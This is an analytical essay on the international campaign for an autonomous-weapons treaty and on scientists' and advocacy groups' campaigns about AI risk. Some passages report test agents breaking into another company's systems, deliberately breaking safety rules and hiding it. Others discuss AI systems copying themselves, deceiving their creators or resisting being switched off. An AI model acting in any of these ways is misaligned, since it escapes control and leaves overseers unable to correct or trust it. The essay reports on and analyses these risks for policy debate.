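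The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has backed a similar treaty since 2021. It argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that one is needed because people who use such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. They give it a general description of a target, and it attacks whatever its sensors match to that description.

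### Ten years in the CCW

Autonomous weapons reached the UN agenda quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, asked states to halt their development, and that November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks. They met informally from 2014 to 2016, and in 2015 an open letter from AI researchers gave the campaign scientific authority. The members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed treaty negotiations in 2018 but could not get consensus.

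In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which confirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Everyone could accept the principles because they do not prohibit anything. Supporters of a treaty could treat them as a first step, and opponents could cite them as proof that existing law was enough. At the next review conference, in December 2021, the members again failed to agree to start negotiations. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

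In 2023 states gave the expert group a three-year mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the result would be legally binding, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" as states commented on it. The group met for a total of ten days in 2025.

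The text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", a looser phrase than the campaign's "meaningful human control", but In den Bosch still found it hard to get agreement. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a treaty by the end of 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that In den Bosch expected states to miss that deadline.

### Smaller states and the General Assembly

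All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, including some 65 that do not belong to the CCW, and none has a veto. The Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but a vote records every government's position. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons there each year since 2023.

Several states laid the groundwork by hosting conferences. Costa Rica brought together Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023, and they jointly called for a treaty. The Philippines hosted a meeting for Asia and the Pacific that December. In April 2024, more than 140 states attended Austria's conference in Vienna. Austrian ambassador Gregor Schusterschitz cited that conference when he called for binding rules by 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

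These countries had experience from the campaign to ban nuclear weapons. Mexico and Austria both hosted conferences in 2014 on the harm these weapons do to people, and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning them. Their foreign ministries therefore had staff who already knew the NGOs and had learned how to assemble a majority without the great powers. They are textbook entrepreneurial states, whose influence came mostly from doing work that larger countries had left undone, such as hosting meetings, drafting resolutions and collecting signatures.

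The table gives the votes in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all members vote before the full Assembly does. The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026). Magnus Løvold writes about the talks for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
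|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW text, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

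The number of supporters hardly changed as the resolutions went from requesting a report to requesting negotiations, which is progress. But over the same period the campaign lost the support of the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions. Because the norm needs the consent of critical states, that loss probably outweighs any gain among other states.

A state can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" without committing to a binding treaty, so other counts of support are lower. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, finds that 130 states have at some point supported a legally binding instrument (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Only 76 had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Seventy of those belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The total was 46 at the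 end of 2025 and jumped in March 2026, when the African members added their support.

The states that speak most are more evenly divided. Of the 26 most active in the March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what would follow. At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin at the conference (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, sponsored the forum with six governments, the ICRC and others.

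Few governments had wanted to run the conference. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reported in 2025 that the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president. The Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually became president.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first formal proposal. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and, by that year's annual meeting, a draft protocol, which is the CCW's term for a binding agreement on one kind of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 22 October a group of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair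 the committee dealing with the subject, circulated a slower plan with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

Russia opened with a dispute over procedure. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", with a guarantee that any member's complaint would end their session. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had closed without adopting an agenda because of this dispute.

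Two years before the 2026 conference, Russia's objections to civil society had forced the annual meeting to proceed informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Russia raised similar objections in 2026 and blocked the agenda again on the conference's opening Monday, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States and Britain both criticised Russia's conditions for observers.

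Once the substantive debate began, treaty supporters outnumbered opponents. By the middle of the week, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The consensus rule allows a single state to block agreement, so opponents worked on the wording instead of trying to win over more states.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, the key parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

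The majority made a series of concessions overnight. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

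The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and the members would have to agree by consensus again to turn it into a protocol. Thöni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), expected the process to work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate. That reading is generous, because the text no longer mentions prohibitions. In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The mandate does at least commit the members to drafting an instrument, which the 2023 mandate for "elements" did not quite do.

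Accounts differ on how far the United States was to blame. It opposed a binding treaty throughout, preferring that each state apply existing law through its own controls, and it suggested allowing five years to settle a mandate. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible for the outcome. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). These accounts are compatible, since Russia refused the last compromises after American resistance had already helped to weaken the text they were based on.

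The position of some European governments is harder to establish. France and Germany were among the 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate in October, yet the same Guardian report lists them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that resisted a new law and favoured a non-binding agreement. Russia, the United States and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed binding rules, but the report says China and Iran expressed support for a protocol or openness to one, so the division does not simply follow military power.

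### Did the campaign copy the landmine ban too closely?

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They predicted that it would struggle because it had borrowed a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons. Landmines are easy to recognise, but autonomy is a function that a software update can add to a remotely piloted drone, so a ban on a category of weapon is hard to define and harder to verify. Landmines also had victims whom campaigners could photograph, and their military value was open to question, whereas autonomous weapons had few known victims and armies expected a great deal from them.

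Rosert and Sauer also thought that the campaign relied too much on the danger to civilians. If machines one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers do, that becomes an argument against a ban. They recommended a legal duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They also recommended appealing to human dignity, on the grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

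The campaign can reply that it had already moved in this direction. The treaty elements it published in 2019 begin with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control, and its materials now make a dignity argument about "digital dehumanisation". Campaigners still defend the older treaties as a guide. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that states will sometimes outlaw a weapon before it spreads, even inside the CCW.

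Rosert and Sauer were right that the landmine strategy would not be enough, but the campaign failed in Geneva because Russia objected to negotiating at all, not because of the definition of the weapon. In one respect, the campaign followed the landmine model less closely than its critics suggest. Canada invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW five months after a disappointing result there on mines, whereas supporters of rules on autonomous weapons were still working within the CCW after thirteen years. Some of them now want to negotiate elsewhere, but their chances depend on whether a treaty without the main military powers would be worth having.

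### Public opinion

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague conference of 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. Campaigners argue that if most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, that counts against the weapons' legality. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed the weapons and 26% favoured them.

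In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) objected that such surveys asked about the weapons without context. He ran two survey experiments on Americans, describing different circumstances to different respondents. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and willingness to use them rose when their use would protect American troops. Opposition therefore depended on circumstances, and a government at war would stress the ones that weakened it.

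In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) tested whether films were responsible for the public's fears about autonomous weapons. Their survey experiment on Americans combined questions about viewing habits with prompts about science fiction. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The researchers did not assign people's viewing habits, so this link may partly reflect the sort of person who watches such films.

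Newer polls find broader opposition, but they do not refute Horowitz. An Ipsos survey in 28 countries, published in 2021, found 61% opposed and 21% in favour. In October 2026 a Dynata survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, Løvold reports, with similar results in France and Germany. Campaign organisations commissioned both polls. The Dynata question also mentioned no drawbacks, which made a treaty to "control the use" of a weapon easy to support. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty after 2022 suggest that drawbacks matter a good deal once people feel threatened.

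### Diplomacy and the battlefield

The weapons arrived sooner than the experts of 2012 expected. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer drones, which gives both a strong reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was describing autonomous weapons as already deployed in Ukraine (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026), and reports that month linked them to civilian deaths.

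Much of what campaigners and journalists say about AI in war concerns systems that help choose targets, rather than autonomous weapons. Israel has used such systems in Gaza and the United States has used them in Iran, in tens of thousands of strikes according to the Guardian. If a person approves each strike, however hastily, the system is not an autonomous weapon in the sense discussed at the CCW. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover the military use of AI that has so far done the most harm, unless its rules on human control also applied to approvals that take only seconds.

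On its present timetable, the CCW would finish its instrument in late 2028, fourteen years after its first meeting on the subject, whereas the Ottawa process took fourteen months. The delay has also changed what the campaign is asking of armies. In 2012 they did not yet have the weapons it wanted them to forgo, but some now rely on autonomous drones and would have to give them up. Yet Ukraine, which is fighting with these drones, was among the states that told the conference they were willing to accept a new protocol.

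## Senior AI scientists as campaigners, 2015 to 2026

An open letter released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015 gave the campaign against autonomous weapons its scientific backing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, helped to organise it, and the Future of Life Institute published it. The letter argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once one major power built them they would become cheap and reach dictators and terrorists. It also drew a parallel with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, arguing that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have no wish to build weapons. Thousands of researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Signing was easy in one respect, since the proposed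 limits applied to armies and not to the signatories' own research.

In January 2017 the institute brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The attendees adopted 23 principles, each of which needed the support of at least 90% of those present. Under the principles, for example, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should strictly control systems that improve or copy themselves. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed, and California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. None of the principles included a threshold, a deadline or a way to check compliance, which probably made it easier to reach 90% support.

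### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Russell came to the subject through a technical problem. The textbook he co-wrote, from which most AI students learn the field, taught them to build machines that pursue a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot specify everything they care about. A machine that is certain of its objective also has a reason to stop people switching it off. Russell proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong. He also tried less academic methods, speaking at the end of *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. It premiered at the CCW in November 2017.

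Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, after working there part-time for a decade, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed this, partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by copying their connection strengths, which brains cannot do. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and that December he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years.

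Bengio had known Russell's argument for years but treated it as a concern for the distant future. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of how long AI might take to match human ability from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. He wrote in 2023 that researchers, himself included, find it hard to accept that their own work could do harm. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. All three men signed the public statements on extinction in 2023 and on superintelligence in 2025.

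People listened to Hinton and Bengio because they had invented much of the technology, and kept listening partly because the two seemed to be speaking against their own interests. Hinton gave up a job and said that part of him regretted his life's work. Warnings from company executives are less persuasive in this way, since calling a product dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Speaking against one's own interest is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere scientist can still be wrong.

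### Chinese and Western scientists together

Another source of authority is agreement between scientists whose governments are rivals. Since October 2023 Chinese and Western researchers have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio and Russell convened with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. In their first statement, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits.

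The proposals then became more international. In September 2024, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere met in Venice and proposed national safety authorities that would agree on red lines, such as an AI system being able to copy itself or deliberately deceive its creators, according to Portside. Fortune (2024) reported that a new international body would ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including model registration and "tripwires". *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that by the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai the scientists wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, and that they met senior Chinese officials and technology executives afterwards.

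These statements make it harder to dismiss limits on AI as one country's scheme to hold back the other. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists think in general, because the organisers invite people who are already worried. In Haas's terms the group is an epistemic community, but AI researchers as a whole disagree too much to be one. The group's access has not yet led to the policy it seeks. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) noted in October that Washington and Beijing had both rejected calls to slow down because they feared a competitive disadvantage.

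### Two scientific panels

Unlike a famous scientist who can get a meeting with a minister, a body with a mandate from governments still has a claim on the minister's attention the following year. The governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific report, and Bengio became its chair. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed include China and India but not the United States.

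The International AI Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content and made no policy recommendations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Hinton, Russell and Yao were senior advisers, as was Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of their warnings. This range of views makes the report credible but limits the conclusions it can reach. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the 2025 edition found that expert opinion on the loss of human control over AI varied "greatly", with some experts considering it implausible and others likely.

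The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, are co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) describes a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. According to Rudaw, the report also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will follow instructions.

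The panel gave its sharpest warning on 21 September 2026, in a brief on how agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and then hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

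Several members used the launch to criticise apocalyptic talk about AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, thought it unhelpful to invest in fear, and Ressa thought the debate was turning into ideology. Barral's employer has an interest in a calm discussion, but Ressa has no such tie. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree.

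### The letter of October 2026

Three weeks later, on 13 October, Bengio called for policy again, this time under his own name. He was one of about 400 scientists from 34 countries who published a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) counts 420 signatories, including Hinton and Russell. The signatories called the summer's failures irresponsible negligence of standard security practice. They wanted anyone developing or testing such models to immediately isolate them completely and to report every containment failure to the new body, which would later make the reports public.

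David Lie of the University of Toronto told Nichols that the drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). This gave them a better claim to expertise than most earlier appeals had, because security researchers know how to isolate a computer and the request does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. The letter also opposed relying on voluntary commitments. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). In September, more than 100 experts had separately asked for independent oversight of AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, 2026).

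LeCun did not sign the letter. Reuters reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The letter's diagnosis is similar, so the disagreement is about whether better engineering will be enough. If agents escaped only because the test environment was poorly secured, isolation solves the problem. If training gives agents goals that they pursue against instructions, the isolation will have to hold against every more capable model. A public registry would help settle this, since repeated escapes from well-secured laboratories would count against LeCun's view.

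Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued that the EU's AI Act can already deal with rogue systems because it covers a model's whole life cycle and requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). The European Commission had sent questions about safety to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the Act's powers extend when systems escape during testing. But Virkkunen did not oppose the scientists' main idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that the EU had backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for a body to monitor AI safety.

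### LeCun's case against the warnings

LeCun's quarrel with his fellow prizewinners is older than these incidents. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. They said evolution gave that wish to humans and other social animals, and engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Russell replied that a robot needs no such wish to resist being switched off. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to resist, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

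He has since also argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks they cannot really plan or understand physical reality, because text carries little of what a small child learns by watching the world. He wants systems that plan with a learned model of the world, under built-in constraints. Since nobody has built such systems yet, he thinks regulating their safety now is as premature as regulating jet airliners would have been in 1925. He also argues that rules on research would mainly hurt open-source developers and leave a few companies in control.

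The claim about planning now looks weak, since the agents of 2026 run on language models and carried out multi-step break-ins. The agents also violated safety instructions, which supports Russell's side of the 2019 argument. LeCun can still answer that a written instruction is much weaker than the built-in constraints he proposes.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI could matter as much as electricity. But their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI's effects will take decades to arrive. Someone must first turn better methods into products, and organisations must then change how they work before the products have much effect. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August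 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, because the easiest skills to test are often the least important in professional work. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was weak evidence of whether it could practise law, and forecasts that use exam results as milestones have the same flaw.

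From this they conclude that people and organisations can keep control of AI without drastic intervention. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make familiar problems such as inequality much worse.

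The argument about slow adoption is a good reply to predictions of sudden economic upheaval, but a weaker one to the UN panel. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment rather than development. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still testing them, so the break-in did not depend on other organizations adopting them.

### What other researchers think

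The largest surveys of AI researchers predate 2025. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15% of them, 2,778 people, replied. Different respondents received differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause it? | 5% | 16% |
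| How likely is it that a human inability to control future AI will cause it? | 10% | 19% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 14% |

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. The means were well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome this bad at 10% or more. Wording affected predictions of timing even more. Respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

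In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AI as general as human intelligence, and 70% opposed halting research towards that goal until people could fully control the result. Opinion may have shifted since the 2026 incidents. These surveys support campaigners who say the risk is a serious concern within the profession, but not those who say the profession as a whole advises a halt.

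### Building, forecasting and governing

People skilled at building AI have not reliably predicted its progress. In 2016 Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing. Other experts have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Leading systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues record.

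Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk deserve even less trust, since there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Their argument is a good reason to ignore Hinton's figure of 10 to 20%. It does not weaken the claim that nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will obey instructions, because that claim is about the present state of the field, in which Hinton and Bengio are experts. Designing an international inspectorate takes different knowledge, of law, verification and what governments will accept.

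Nuclear scientists had to acquire that knowledge. In the summer of 1945 Leo Szilard and some 70 colleagues on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, and achieved nothing. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together to work for years on details such as how to detect nuclear tests, which helped prepare the partial test ban of 1963. IDAIS resembles Pugwash more than the petition, but by 1963 the superpowers wanted some kind of agreement on testing.

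Biologists got results much faster. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain gene-splicing experiments, and laboratories complied. After the Asilomar meeting of 1975, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. The biologists who asked for the pause were running such experiments themselves, and one public agency funded much of the work. Hinton and Bengio do not run the companies they want to restrain, and those companies do not depend on public grants.

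## Open letters and campaign groups, 2023 to 2026

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed most of the big public statements on advanced AI, but staff at a few nonprofits drafted them, decided what to ask for and recruited the other signatories. The Future of Life Institute organised three of the five best-known statements. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit, organised the fourth. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy group, led the fifth.

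| Statement | Organiser | Demand | Addressee | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI labs, and governments if the labs did not act quickly | 31,810 people, including AI researchers and technology executives | No company paused |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | CAIS | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody named | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, and the heads of three leading AI companies | Later campaigns quoted it; it proposed no measure |
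| Red lines call, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including former heads of state and some AI company staff | No agreement by early December 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | 134,015 people, including scientists, clergy, retired officials and celebrities | British and American bills in September 2026, neither of them law |
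| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 33 principles, from an off-switch to criminal liability for executives | Companies and lawmakers, mostly by implication | 908 people and 313 organisations, including unions, churches and parents' groups | A wider coalition, but no law based on the whole list |

### Short texts and precise demands

The extinction-risk statement is a single 22-word sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, explained at the time that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, which did not require them to change anything. None of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier, which called for their companies to stop training.

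The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause, with a threshold and a minimum length. The threshold was inexact because the letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to "larger" ones, and a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

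The precise demand also lost the institute allies with opposing views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper on the dangers of language models the letter cites, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing. Altman agreed that caution was needed but thought the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

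Signature totals are weak evidence that short texts do better. The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* has about four times as many names as the pause letter, but a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō supplied 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures it had at an earlier count. Recruitment and eligibility also differed, since CAIS sought experts and public figures, and the Pro-Human declaration is open only to organisations and prominent individuals. The identity of the signatories is more informative than their number, because the heads of the leading companies signed the text that placed the fewest demands on them.

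The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but it endorses no specific one and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This vagueness let OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese AI company Z.ai support the same text. Anyone will be able to check whether governments met the deadline, but the call gives no way to tell whether a particular AI system crosses a line.

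The Pro-Human declaration has plenty of content, but its signatories make only a loose commitment to it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they "agree with the spirit" of the principles. One signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, although the third principle would prohibit developing superintelligence under present conditions. (Suleyman calls the goal "humanist" superintelligence, which presumably helps.)

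### From a pause to a prohibition

The delay proposed in the 2023 letter could have ended after six months. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement has no end date and would be lifted only if two conditions were met, so developers would have to show that superintelligence is safe. Landmine campaigners had similarly reversed the burden of proof by asking armies to show that they needed mines.

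The signatories did not quite agree on what to call the proposal. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the safety condition better than the condition of public support, since a system could be safe and still lack that support.

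Nobody has specified how to measure that support. The institute published a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, even people with no opinion. The 64% is the relevant figure, and it already shows majority support.

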